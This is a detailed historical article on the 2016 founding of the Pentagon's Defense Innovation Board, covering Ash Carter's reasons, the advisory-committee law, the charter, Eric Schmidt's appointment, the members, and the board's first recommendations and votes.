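# The Founding of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016

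## Why Carter wanted a new advisory board, 2015 to early 2016

The Defense Innovation Board was a committee of outside experts that advised the US secretary of defense on what the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) could learn from innovators outside the military. Ash Carter, secretary of defense under President Barack Obama, announced it on 2 March 2016 as the Defense Innovation Advisory Board. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and most of its members came from technology companies and universities. The board could recommend changes but not order them. In 2026, about nine years after Carter left office, the Pentagon merged it into another body.

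Carter, who had not planned to work on defense, studied physics and medieval history at Yale and took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford. In 1979, according to WIRED's *DoD Head Ashton Carter Enlists Silicon Valley to Transform the Military*, mentors who had worked on the Manhattan Project encouraged him to spend a year at the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment. There he studied where to put a large nuclear missile so that it would survive a Soviet first strike, as he recalled in Kleiner Perkins' *An Interview with Defense Secretary Ash Carter* (2016). He liked working on something important to which he could contribute, and he kept going back to Washington. He became the Pentagon's head of acquisition in 2009 and later deputy secretary. He left in 2013, held visiting posts at Stanford, and then became secretary of defense in February 2015.

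### Commercial technology and a slow buyer

Carter had held the core of his argument since at least 2001, when he wrote in a book chapter that advanced technology, once largely the Pentagon's own creation, was becoming commercial and global. To keep its lead, he argued, the US military would have to be "the world's fastest adapter and adopter of commercial technology". Christopher Kirchhoff, who later helped lead one of Carter's new offices, quotes the chapter in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?* (2023). He writes that by the time Carter became secretary, American business was outspending the federal government on research and development by more than three to one, and Apple and Google were each worth more on the stock market than the entire US defense industry.

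Carter made this argument in Silicon Valley on 23 April 2015, in Stanford's annual Drell Lecture, which he titled "Rewiring the Pentagon". No sitting secretary of defense had spoken in the Valley for 20 years, according to *Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy*, published by CISAC, the Stanford center that hosted the lecture. He reminded his listeners how much of their industry had started with public money. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation* lists his examples: the Global Positioning System began as a defense project, a National Science Foundation grant paid for work on Google's search algorithm, and both Apple's Siri and Google's self-driving cars grew out of programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies had then turned this research into products that the government had never imagined. Anyone could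 now buy some of these products, including people who might use them against American forces.

Carter proposed partnership but conceded that the Pentagon was a difficult partner. In remarks quoted in Defense News' *Carter Calls on Silicon Valley* (2015), he said he did not want to lose a good idea because "the Pentagon bureaucracy was too slow to fund something" or because the department was unwilling to work with enough startups. He also tried to calm companies' fear that selling to the military would mean handing over their intellectual property, telling the audience that the government could not force a business to sell it.

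In a speech at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on 1 March 2016, the day before he announced the board, Carter tied this argument to the defense budget. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's text of the speech, *Securing the Oceans, the Internet, and Space*, he began with Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and terrorism, and explained that the department had to prepare for all five at once. He then recalled that when he started out in physics, most major technology came from America and the government sponsored much of it. Now, he said, far more of it was commercial, and the competition was global. He said the department would spend $71.8 billion on research and development the next year, more than twice what Intel, Apple and Google together had spent the year before.

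That last comparison complicates the claim that industry had left the department behind. With $71.8 billion for research, the department did not lack money. Carter gave his clearest account of what it did lack in a speech that June, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Remarks at Defense One Tech Summit*. He argued that the Cold War arms race had favored whoever had more or better weapons, while the present one also depended on speed: "how we buy things, how quickly we buy them", from whom, and how fast the forces could put them to new uses.

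Carter had some evidence that the Pentagon could move faster. As head of acquisition he had helped get mine-resistant armored vehicles to troops in Afghanistan, and he told Kleiner Perkins that the department had gone from the idea to thousands of vehicles in the field, with trained drivers, in 18 months. But it took a war and a special fast track outside the normal purchasing system to do it.

The part of Carter's Commonwealth Club speech that bears most directly on the board also compared the department with the companies around San Francisco. Those companies constantly reorganized themselves, competed for talented people and looked for savings, and Carter wanted the Pentagon to do the same. He was treating technology firms as models of how to run an organization, regardless of what they might sell him.

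### Mistrust on the other side

Many of those firms had little wish to be partners. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces a common version of the story to a 1993 Pentagon dinner later known as "the Last Supper". William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense and one of Carter's mentors, warned about two dozen defense executives that the end of the Cold War would bring deep and lasting cuts. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 defense firms to five very large ones. Executives at newer defense companies like to tell this story, but the Bulletin also gives a simpler explanation, which is that the next generation of Silicon Valley companies could make so much money from consumers and other businesses that they had no reason to put up with the Pentagon.

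In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had intercepted data from Facebook, Google and other companies. According to WIRED, the companies felt that the government had lied to them by offering to help protect them from surveillance while it spied on the traffic to their data centers. They also feared losing foreign sales. The research firm Forrester first put the cost to American companies' overseas business at $180 billion, then later cut the estimate to $47 billion. CISAC called relations since the leaks "frosty at best". Carter told WIRED that the leaks had done serious damage, but many in the industry blamed the surveillance.

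Startups had more practical complaints. Most of them wanted the Pentagon's money, according to WIRED, but becoming a supplier was a long and difficult process. In a 2014 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that half of the department's requests for proposals drew only one bid. Jason Tama, a Coast Guard officer who spent a year interviewing founders, reported that they saw the department as "a bad customer" that favored large, traditional contractors. The rocket company SpaceX waited two years for certification to launch military satellites, and in that time the Air Force awarded its established rival a contract for 28 launches. Startups also faced cultural obstacles. At a meeting with entrepreneurs after the Drell Lecture, one founder told Carter that some of his engineers would never get a security clearance, meaning that they smoked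 marijuana. Carter suggested that this didn't have to be a problem.

A new dispute began in the weeks before the board's announcement, when Apple refused to obey a court order, obtained by the FBI, to help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California. Nextgov's *Carter sizes up emerging technology in Silicon Valley visit* describes Carter trying to calm the dispute. He would not discuss the case, which he called a matter for law enforcement, but he told the Commonwealth Club that strong encryption was good and that no single case should drive policy. At the RSA security conference the next day, hours after announcing the board, he went further, saying to applause that he was "not a believer in back doors", meaning deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities into encrypted systems. He worried that Congress would write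 a bad law "in anger or grief", or that Russia or China would set the rules instead.

People in Washington were also suspicious of the technology industry. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee whom the Bulletin quotes, wrote that they took Apple's refusal as more proof that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious". Carter was asking technology executives to advise the Pentagon while Apple was fighting the government in court and a fair number of his colleagues thought Apple was in the wrong.

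### DIUx, the Defense Digital Service and the board

Carter had already created two offices to work on the problem. One, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), was meant to find useful commercial technology and introduce the companies that made it to the parts of the military that might buy it. Carter announced DIUx in the Drell Lecture, and it opened in August 2015 at Moffett Field in Mountain View, near Google's headquarters. When Nextgov visited six months later, the office had about 20 staff. It brought several companies to meet Carter, including Saildrone, which made wind-powered boats that carried sensors, and Qadium, which scanned devices for security flaws.

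The Defense Digital Service brought software engineers into the Pentagon for a year or two, or sometimes for a single project. Carter told Kleiner Perkins that he was trying to recreate his own start in government, when he was asked to come to Washington for one year. Pellerin (2016), in *Carter: DoD Must Innovate to Lead in a Competitive World*, describes the service's head, Chris Lynch, as a serial entrepreneur who had worked at Microsoft and who recruited coders from Google, Palantir and Shopify. His team improved the exchange of data between the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs so that veterans could get their benefits sooner. It also helped run Hack the Pentagon, which paid vetted hackers for the security flaws they found. Technology companies had offered such "bug bounties" for years, but no part of the federal government had tried one. By May 2016 more than 1,400 hackers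 had signed up and found more than 80 flaws that qualified for a reward.

DIUx had a harder first year. By Carter's count in the Belfer Center's *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*, it had contacted more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and arranged funding for nearly two dozen projects. But it could not sign contracts quickly, and Kirchhoff writes that this first version "failed to take root". On 11 May 2016 Carter relaunched it as "DIUx 2.0", replacing its director with a group of partners under Raj Shah, a fighter pilot who had co-founded a technology startup. Carter also had the unit report directly to him, planned a second office in Boston and asked for $30 million in new funding. Kirchhoff was one of the incoming partners, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the people he replaced, but Carter also admitted to "some shortcomings" when he announced the change.

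Neither office could do much about the rest of the department. According to Kirchhoff, even at the end of Carter's term the two offices and the board together had little more than a hundred people and a budget of less than $100 million. DIUx could introduce a startup to a general, but the startup still had to get through the purchasing rules, and Nextgov observed that the unit's fate depended partly on whether those rules were reformed. Carter wanted the board to advise him on how the Pentagon itself should change. On the day of the announcement, an interviewer asked him whether startups could expect three-month trials and six-month sales. Carter answered that he had discussed exactly this with Schmidt that morning, and that the board would "invent those methods that allow us to become more agile".

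### The law on advisory committees and the boards Carter already had

Carter could ask executives for their opinions one at a time, and he often did. But when a federal agency sets up a group that includes outsiders and asks it for advice, the group is generally a federal advisory committee, subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Congress passed the act in 1972, partly out of concern that private interests were using such groups to influence policy out of public view.

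FACA lets the agency ignore the committee's advice, but the committee must follow strict procedures in giving it. Before the committee can meet, the agency must file a charter that sets out the committee's duties, size and budget and the official to whom it reports. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. The committee must announce its meetings in advance and hold them in public, unless there is a legal ground for closing them, such as classified information. It must also keep minutes and let the public see its records. A government employee, the designated federal officer, must call and attend every meeting and approve its agenda.

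The secretary of defense already had several advisory boards, and Carter had sat on two of them, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Policy Board. He explained why he wanted another in his essay *The Pentagon Must Think Outside of Its Five-Sided Box*. The Defense Science Board consisted of scientists and technologists who knew weapons systems and defense research in depth. Members of the Defense Policy Board had experience making foreign and defense policy, and members of the Defense Business Board understood the Pentagon's enormous business operations. The members of all three boards knew defense well, but Carter chose the new board's members largely for what they had done elsewhere, hoping they would suggest methods that had worked in their own organizations. His model for such ideas was Hack the Pentagon, a practice that was routine in the technology industry but that the department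 had never tried.

Both the new board and the Defense Business Board were meant to bring management ideas to the secretary, and Carter distinguished them by their members. He accepted that outsiders could teach the department only so much, because "the military is not a company". He wrote the essay after the board's first public meeting in October 2016. In it he defends a board he had already set up, and he does not say what alternatives he weighed at the start of that year, such as adding a few technology executives to one of the older boards.

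Carter was probably also thinking about time, since he had less than a year left in office when he announced the board. His interviewer at the RSA conference asked what would happen to all these projects under the next secretary. Carter replied that "the logic is compelling" and that he hoped to leave "a little groove" for his successors. That spring he described the board as a source of advice for future secretaries as well as for himself. Under FACA, though, one of them would need to renew its charter within two years.

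## The announcement, the charter and the choice of Eric Schmidt, March to December 2016

Carter offered Schmidt the job in January 2016 at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Schmidt recalled the conversation in The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020). Carter walked into "one of these dumpy hotels" with a few aides, explained his plan and told Schmidt that he would be the perfect chairman. Schmidt said no, because he was busy and had no military background. Carter replied that the armed forces were falling behind companies like Google and Facebook in software and artificial intelligence and needed someone with Schmidt's expertise. Schmidt eventually agreed. This is Schmidt's account, and Carter did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

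Schmidt knew the Pentagon a little better than his first answer suggests. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he worked on DARPA-funded distributed computing. In 2012 he joined Pentagon officials for classified briefings on cybersecurity, and in 2015 he attended a seminar that Carter hosted on the government's use of technology. *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that he also sat on President Obama's council of science and technology advisers. The administration had reportedly considered him for secretary of commerce.

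His post at Alphabet left him time for such work. As chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, Schmidt took the company public and expanded it into smartphones, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Then Larry Page, one of the founders, took over as chief executive and Schmidt became executive chairman. In that job, he told The New York Times, "I ran around and gave speeches, and went to Brussels". He remained executive chairman until December 2017 while also chairing the Pentagon's board, and holding both roles led to complaints about conflicts of interest.

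### The announcement and the reaction

On 2 March, Pentagon press secretary Peter Cook compared the new board with the Defense Business Board, which advised the department on the best private-sector business practices (Cook, 2016, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*). The new board would do the same for practices in innovation. Cook listed subjects that Silicon Valley companies knew well: building prototypes quickly, improving products in repeated small steps, using data analysis in business decisions, mobile and cloud applications, and sharing information within an organization. He promised "quick solutions to DoD problems".

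Cook cited Schmidt's position at Alphabet and his book *How Google Works* as reasons for choosing him. Cook thought these gave Schmidt an unusual understanding of how companies encourage innovation. When Kleiner Perkins interviewed Carter that day, he gave two reasons of his own: Schmidt was brilliant and knew the innovative process very well, and "he's willing to do it". The audience laughed, but Carter insisted that he meant it, and the refusal in Davos had given him reason to value willingness.

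Carter and Schmidt also spoke to reporters. Schmidt said he had a list of possible members but had not contacted any of them, according to the Reuters story in Firstpost's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt to head new Pentagon innovation board* (2016). The Pentagon thought the board might meet as early as April, but the board's first public meeting took place in October.

Journalists had no other members to write about, so they wrote about Google. The most favorable account was Defense One's *Pentagon Googles 'Innovation,' Taps Eric Schmidt* (2016), which treated the company as better than the Pentagon at using the Pentagon's own research. In 2005 a Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun built a car that drove itself across 150 miles of the Mojave Desert for a DARPA competition. Google hired Thrun and started a self-driving car program. Ten years later the military still had no robotic convoys.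 Defense One called this "a clear example" of why the department needed advice from people like Schmidt.

Others disliked the idea. The Next Web's *Uhh Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt is joining the Pentagon’s new innovation board* (2016) called it "potentially the most frightening thing I've ever heard", since Google knew so much about everyone's lives and owned humanoid robots. The piece was half a joke, but the worry about personal data was real less than three years after the Snowden leaks. The technology blogger John Gruber (2016) simply predicted a future headline, "Google to Become Major Defense Contractor".

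At the time, Google seemed to be moving away from military work. It had bought two robotics companies with ties to DARPA, Boston Dynamics and the Japanese firm Schaft, and then withdrew Schaft from a DARPA contest with a $2 million prize. Defense One reported that Google officials had told the press they would honor Boston Dynamics' existing military contracts but were not looking for more. Carter's choice of the chairman of a company that did not particularly want his department's business fits his interest in how such companies worked rather than in what they sold.

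### What the charter provided

On 2 March the board was still a plan. The Department of Defense's *Carter Greeting* (2016), a captioned photograph, shows Schmidt arriving at the Pentagon as chairman on 14 March. The board then had no charter and no other members. On 1 April the department announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it was establishing the charter. It filed the charter, *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board*, on 15 April.

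The charter is four pages long, and much of it covers points that FACA requires. It directed the board to give the secretary and deputy secretary of defense independent advice on "innovative means to address future challenges". The advice could concern the department's organization and processes, its business methods, or its uses of technology. The charter omitted Cook's list of Silicon Valley specialties and his promise of quick solutions. Its wording was broad enough to let the board consider almost any question about how the Pentagon ran itself.

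The board reported directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary, who "may act upon" its recommendations. The office of the Deputy Chief Management Officer supported the board and had to make sure the board obeyed the law, but it could not approve or change the board's advice before it reached the secretary.

The designated federal officer had more control over the board's daily business than its chair did. The officer called meetings, approved agendas and could end a meeting if the officer judged that the public interest required it. The officer or an approved alternate had to be present throughout every board and subcommittee meeting. The charter provided for consulting the chair about when to meet, but Schmidt could not call a meeting himself. The department expected at least four meetings a year.

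The charter described the need for advice as continuing, but it had to be renewed within two years, by April 2018, well into the next administration. The Department of Defense (2018) announced a renewal that month.

Members served without pay, apart from travel costs, for terms of one to four years that the department had to renew annually. Those from outside government became special government employees, which let them keep their private jobs but placed them under federal ethics rules. Each had to give their own best judgment "without representing any particular point of view" and free of conflicts of interest. Some federal committees include members who openly represent an industry or a union, but the Pentagon did not use such members unless Congress or the president told it to, according to the Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan Defense Innovation Advisory Board*, which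 accompanied the charter. An executive from Amazon or Google was thus supposed to advise as an individual, and this arrangement relied heavily on the conflict-of-interest rules.

The charter was strictest about subcommittees. Only the secretary or deputy secretary could authorize one, in writing. A subcommittee had to bring all its findings to the full board for discussion, and its members could not report to the department or any federal employee, even in conversation. A subcommittee that included a majority of the board might have to follow the same rules on public notice and open meetings as the board itself. Without these limits, a few members could have settled a question in private and taken their answer straight to an official, making the public meeting a formality. The department could also bring in outside specialists, but they could not vote or join in the deliberations.

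The public could inspect the board's records, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Under the Department of Defense notice of 1 April, anyone could also send the board a written statement at any time, and the designated federal officer had to pass it on to the members.

### Where the press statement and the charter differed

Cook had promised in March that the board would "not engage in discussion of military operations or strategy". The charter contains no such rule, though its description of the board's duties focuses on management and technology, which is consistent with the promise. The promise was only a policy, so Carter or a later secretary could drop it without amending the charter.

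Some journalists also read more into it than Cook had said. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Schmidt's group would have no access to information about operations strategy, although Cook had ruled out only discussion of operations. By July that reading was plainly wrong. Schmidt visited the headquarters of US Special Operations Command in Tampa, where he sat in on operational briefings and saw live video feeds, according to The New York Times. Listening to a briefing is arguably different from the board discussing operations, but it would have been difficult to advise commanders on their software without learning what they used it for.

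The size of the board changed too. Cook wrote of up to 12 people, and the charter allowed 15. CNNMoney understood Cook's figure to include Schmidt, while Reisinger understood it to mean 12 people besides him.

The more important difference concerned who chose the members. Cook announced that Carter and Schmidt would select them jointly, and Carter told Kleiner Perkins that he would give Schmidt "substantial latitude" because he wanted the smartest people. Under the membership plan, however, only the secretary or deputy secretary could invite anyone to join or authorize an appointment. Existing members, the designated federal officer and the staff of the Deputy Chief Management Officer could nominate candidates. The department's lawyers and its committee management office then checked the list against the charter and the law. After the secretary or deputy secretary approved the names, each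 candidate had to complete the paperwork and meet the ethics requirements before the Deputy Chief Management Officer certified the appointment.

Schmidt could propose names and Carter could accept them all, and the law would still treat Schmidt's proposals as advice. The Deputy Chief Management Officer was formally responsible for appointing the chair from among the approved members, but Carter had already chosen Schmidt six weeks before the department filed the charter.

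It is harder to tell how much influence Schmidt had in practice. Carter praised him in June and again in July for putting the board together. One of the new members, Milo Medin, was a vice president at Google, and another, Eric Lander, co-chaired the White House science council on which Schmidt sat. But Carter had his own contacts. On the West Coast trip during which he announced the board, he told a Seattle audience that he hoped to see innovators from the area on it, as quoted in Hilltop Times' *Carter stresses need for DOD innovation during Seattle event* (2016). He also visited Amazon and thanked its founder, Jeff Bezos, for "a really interesting conversation", according to the Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Carter following his Visit to Amazon Headquarters*. Bezos was on the list of board members that July.

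### The members

Carter named the first three members on 10 June, at the Defense One Tech Summit in Washington. They were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; William McRaven, a retired admiral; and Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein. Carter announced the rest on 26 July while opening the second DIUx office, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016) gives the full list, with biographies.

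| Background | Members and their posts in July 2016 |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Eric Schmidt (chair), executive chairman of Alphabet; Jeff Bezos, chief executive of Amazon; Danny Hillis, computer theorist and co-founder of Applied Invention; Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and partner at the investment firm Greylock; Marne Levine, chief operating officer of Instagram; Milo Medin, vice president for access services at Google |
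| Aerospace and defense industry | J. Michael McQuade, senior vice president for science and technology at United Technologies |
| Universities and science | Adam Grant, organizational psychologist at the Wharton School; Eric Lander, geneticist and director of the Broad Institute; Richard Murray, engineer at the California Institute of Technology; Cass Sunstein, law professor at Harvard; Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist and director of the Hayden Planetarium |
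| Armed forces | William McRaven, former head of US Special Operations Command and chancellor of the University of Texas System |
| Nonprofit organizations | Walter Isaacson, chief executive of the Aspen Institute; Jennifer Pahlka, founder of Code for America |

Tyson and Bezos got most of the attention, and Fort Worth Business Press' *Increasingly eclectic Pentagon innovation board adds Neil deGrasse Tyson, Jeff Bezos* remarked on the board's "star power". Mehta (2016), in *Neil deGrasse Tyson, Jeff Bezos Join Defense Innovation Board*, thought McQuade's selection was also notable because United Technologies was the only traditional defense contractor involved. However, Mehta pointed out that Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, was helping to develop a rocket engine for military launches.

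Most members came from outside the Pentagon but had experience in government. McRaven had commanded special operations forces until 2014. Sunstein had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, Levine had been chief of staff of the National Economic Council, and Pahlka had helped found the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into civilian agencies. Medin had managed a major internet connection point on the West Coast while at NASA. They had some idea of why bureaucracies fail to act on good advice, which an executive straight from a startup might have had to learn.

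The charter required members to have "some or all" of three qualifications: sound judgment in leading a large, complex organization, success in bringing new technology into such an organization, and success in developing new technology concepts. The Department of Defense's *Department Announces New Defense Business Board Members* (2015) uses nearly the same words for the first, so the drafters probably borrowed it. Bezos could have qualified on any of the three. Grant is harder to place, since his official biography describes research and books about how innovators champion new ideas and why helping others leads to success. That expertise was useful for Carter's aim of changing the Pentagon's culture, but the charter did not list it as a qualification.

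FACA also requires a fair balance of viewpoints. In the Department of Defense membership plan, the section on points of view only repeats the three qualifications, and the entry for other factors to balance is "N/A". Under this plan, a board made up entirely of successful innovators could count as balanced if its members had succeeded in somewhat different ways. The plan did not require a member who was skeptical of bringing Silicon Valley's methods into the military, or one who represented the workforce that would have to adopt them.

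Accounts of the board's size differ. DoD News announced "nine additional members" in July, and Mehta counted ten, but both printed a list with eleven new names. Adding Schmidt and the three people named in June gives 15, the figure in most of the coverage. Inside Defense described the board that met in October as Schmidt and 19 others. Only 15 members had been named by then, so the reporter may have mistaken the legal maximum, which was 20 at that point, for the actual number.

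The 15 were people Carter had named, and some had not yet formally joined. DoD News headed its list "current and prospective" members and explained that each had to complete the department's entry process before the appointment took effect. Bezos never completed that process.

### The amendments

The 15 names filled every seat under the original charter. On 26 July, the day Carter announced the last of them, an official signed a notice enlarging the board. The Department of Defense published the notice in the Federal Register on 1 August 2016. It raised the limit to 20 members and shortened the name to the Defense Innovation Board. Carter had preferred the shorter name from the start and used it in his interview on 2 March.

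The same notice gave ex officio seats to the chairs of the three older boards, on science, policy and business. These chairs did not count toward the limit of 20 members and could not vote or take part in deliberations. The department did not explain why it included them. The most likely purpose was to keep four boards with overlapping interests informed about one another, although chairs who could not join the deliberations could do little to prevent duplication. The Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan Defense Innovation Board*, dated 15 August, also includes the new limit and the three extra seats.

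The department amended the charter again on 9 December. In its notice of 25 November, it said this second amendment would update the estimates of the board's operating costs and staff. The board had already grown before December, but a reader could easily mistake the increase for a December change because the department's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* gives only the 9 December date and the original filing date.

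## The staff, the visits and the first recommendations, 2016 to January 2017

Joshua Marcuse became the board's first executive director in August 2016, two months before its first public meeting. Unlike most of the members, he came from inside the Pentagon, where he had been the policy office's senior adviser on innovation. According to *Joshua Marcuse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, he took that post in 2012 and worked on leadership development and organizational change. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Joshua Marcuse photo and bio* adds that he had a certificate in change management and had trained to teach design thinking, a method of developing products that starts with studying their users.

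Marcuse ran the board's daily work, while Roma Laster, the designated federal officer, had to make sure the board obeyed the law on advisory committees. Their duties overlapped in practice. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) for the October meeting directed public comments to Marcuse, although in April they were to go to the designated federal officer. He also registered visitors and arranged their escorts into the building. At the meetings he introduced the members and read out their proposals, and he told reporters how the department was acting on them. In a second role, he advised the Deputy Chief Management Officer on how to encourage innovation among the department's workers.

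The department had planned for a much smaller operation. When it filed the Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* in April, it estimated that travel, meetings and contract support would cost $600,000 a year and that the work would take one full-time employee. That was probably too few for 15 busy people who wanted to visit bases around the world. The Defense Innovation Board's *Charter*, as amended in December, raised the estimates to $1.5 million and seven employees.

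The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for 9 January list six people as staff support. Marcuse is listed as executive director, and Michael Gable, who opened the meeting, as alternate designated federal officer. Kaly McKenna was an Air Force major. The other three, Francine Anderson, Nicolas Lopez and Aaron Schumacher, have no titles in the minutes. Laster is on the April 2017 list but not the January one. Adding her makes seven, the same as the December estimate, but this may be a coincidence, because the estimate measures hours of work and the minutes list who supported a particular meeting.

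### The visits

Over the summer, members visited Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, ships docked in San Diego and US Cyber Command. In Tampa they visited the headquarters of Special Operations Command and of Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Federal Times reported that Schmidt spent two days in late September traveling with Carter to learn about the nuclear forces.

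Schmidt told the October meeting that the board was in its "user research phase". Software companies use the term for watching and interviewing people before designing a product for them. Schmidt said there was "nothing like understanding what people do and how they do it" when recommending changes. The approach suited a board whose members mostly knew little about military work.

Several recommendations grew out of particular conversations. A young officer told the board that he was a cybersecurity expert but would rotate to a different job in a year. In remarks quoted by Federal News Network, Schmidt said the officer was "complaining to us without complaining that that was really stupid". At Nellis, Medin saw weapons software being tested and thought the units were excellent but poorly equipped to look for security flaws the way Silicon Valley companies did. McRaven, whose old command could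 develop and buy equipment quickly, was frustrated to meet infantrymen and pilots who were just as clever and eager to innovate but had to get through layers of bureaucracy first.

From 17 to 21 October, members visited bases in Central Command's region for classified briefings. The department published its notice of this closed meeting five days before it began, although the rules normally require 15. The Department of Defense (2016) waived the requirement in that notice, citing unspecified "difficulties beyond the control" of the department. By January, members had also been to Bagram air base in Afghanistan, an aircraft carrier, US Pacific Command, a missile range in the Pacific, and Army and Air Force research laboratories. Not every member went on every trip, and Schmidt spoke of "portions" of the board.

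One example came from an air operations center in Qatar, which members probably visited on the October trip. Richard Murray, the Caltech engineer, described it at the 4 April meeting, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017). The staff had software that had been through the whole purchasing process and still did not do the job. Murray thought a few programmers could have fixed it in days, but the center had none available, so the staff went back to a whiteboard.

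### The October meeting

The board held its first public meeting at the Pentagon on Wednesday, 5 October 2016. The meeting lasted two hours, and that afternoon the board held four hours of classified discussions with senior officials. According to FedScoop's *Board calls for Pentagon chief innovation officer position*, the department had certified many members, including Tyson and Pahlka, only days earlier. Much of the summer's research therefore took place before these members had formally joined.

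The members presented 11 interim recommendations. Carter said he was pleased that they had come back with early findings and asked for feedback, instead of returning later with a report of several hundred pages. The table lists the recommendations in the order and groups used in the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017). The board had revised some of them by the time of the fact sheet.

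| Group | Recommendation | What the department would do |
|---|---|---|
| People and culture | 1. Chief innovation officer | Appoint an advocate for innovation, with an office to run contests and training |
| People and culture | 2. Computer science | Create a military career track for computer scientists and recruit more technical staff |
| People and culture | 3. Experimentation | Reward managers who try new ideas and encourage differing views |
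| Technology and capabilities | 4. Security of weapons | Have Cyber Command and the National Security Agency regularly check weapons software for flaws |
| Technology and capabilities | 5. Artificial intelligence (AI) | Establish a center to study AI and machine learning |
| Technology and capabilities | 6. Purchasing waivers | Make more use of existing exemptions from the purchasing rules |
| Technology and capabilities | 7. Innovation offices | Invest more in DARPA, DIUx and similar offices, and connect them better |
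| Practices and operations | 8. Access to code | Require access to the source code of systems built for the department, with the right to modify it |
| Practices and operations | 9. Software teams | Place programmers at each major command |
| Practices and operations | 10. Computing | Move to cloud computing, with plentiful computing power and bandwidth |
| Practices and operations | 11. Bureaucracy | Reward people who simplify processes and cut paperwork |

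Some of these recommendations had been bolder or more specific in October. The board had proposed a security review of every system in the department, but later limited it to weapons and made it a regular event. It had also listed bonuses among the rewards for managers, but the January fact sheet does not mention them. Levine had proposed a "digital ROTC", modeled on the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, in which the Pentagon would pay students' college tuition in return for service. She admitted that this "may require hard budget choices" but thought it was cheap compared with the cost of cyberattacks. The final version calls only for new and expanded programs to attract technical talent.

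In October, McRaven suggested giving regional commanders authority to buy small items of technology themselves, while large weapons programs went through the normal system. The board did not make this a separate recommendation. The software teams in Recommendation 9 would partly serve the same purpose, because a commander could have them solve a problem without writing a formal requirement or choosing a vendor, but the teams could not buy anything for the commander.

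Members agreed that culture would be the hardest thing to change. They wanted people to be able to test an idea and fail without ending their careers, but Federal Times observed that it was unclear how to achieve this. During the public comment period, several junior and mid-level officers complained about the Pentagon's aversion to risk. Schmidt described the board's work as "more of a contact sport" and promised reporters that it would not write "a report without impact".

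### Carter's response

Carter responded 23 days later at a conference on defense technology in Washington, where he accepted three of the proposals (Carter, 2016, *Secretary of Defense Speech*). The department would recruit more military and civilian computer scientists and software engineers through officer training and a scholarship program. It would also invest in machine learning and create the post of chief innovation officer, a senior adviser to the secretary who would sponsor innovation contests, provide training, and build software and networks for sharing ideas. Carter noted that IBM, Intel and Google already ran such contests.

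Carter announced what he would do with three of the board's 11 proposals before the board had voted on any of them. He was free to act on interim advice, and with the presidential election 11 days away, he had good reason not to wait. The formal vote came in January.

His choices were also relatively easy to announce, because a new adviser, a recruiting drive and a prize competition would neither force contractors to open their source code nor change how commanders bought things. Sunstein had said in October that the department could set up the innovation office "in a hurry", but the "significant" legal and logistical problems he also saw turned out to matter more.

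### The January votes

Ten members attended the second public meeting, on 9 January 2017. Bezos, Hillis, Hoffman, Isaacson and Murray were absent, as were the chairs of the three older advisory boards. The meeting lasted 90 minutes and covered all 11 earlier recommendations and a new one, so each got less than eight minutes on average.

The proposal for a chief innovation officer was the only one that split the board. Schmidt argued that innovators across the department did not share what they knew and that a senior champion could spread their methods, but would need resources. Tyson saw symbolic value in giving someone such a high rank. Pahlka, who had watched state and local governments create such posts, was more cautious and thought the post's success depended on the officer's budget and authority to change policies. The recommendation passed nine to one. The minutes do not name the dissenter,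 and Pahlka's remarks do not show that it was her, since she also said the idea could work.

The other ten recommendations passed unanimously, but some members had doubts. During the discussion of experimentation, Levine described posters at her company urging people to "fail harder". Lander strongly supported the recommendation but did not know how to make failure acceptable in an organization where people naturally say that failure is not an option. Sunstein warned that attempts to change a culture often fail because the instructions are ambiguous, and that this recommendation might be ambiguous too. The board approved it anyway, and Schmidt asked Grant to make the wording more precise.

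The members' disagreement about computer science was more practical. Most of the discussion favored letting specialists stay in their field, but Grant cautioned that people find it harder to question their own assumptions after two or three years, and suggested rotating them within the specialty. McRaven proposed sending them to work in industry for two or three years, which would fit Carter's wish for people to move between the Pentagon and technology companies.

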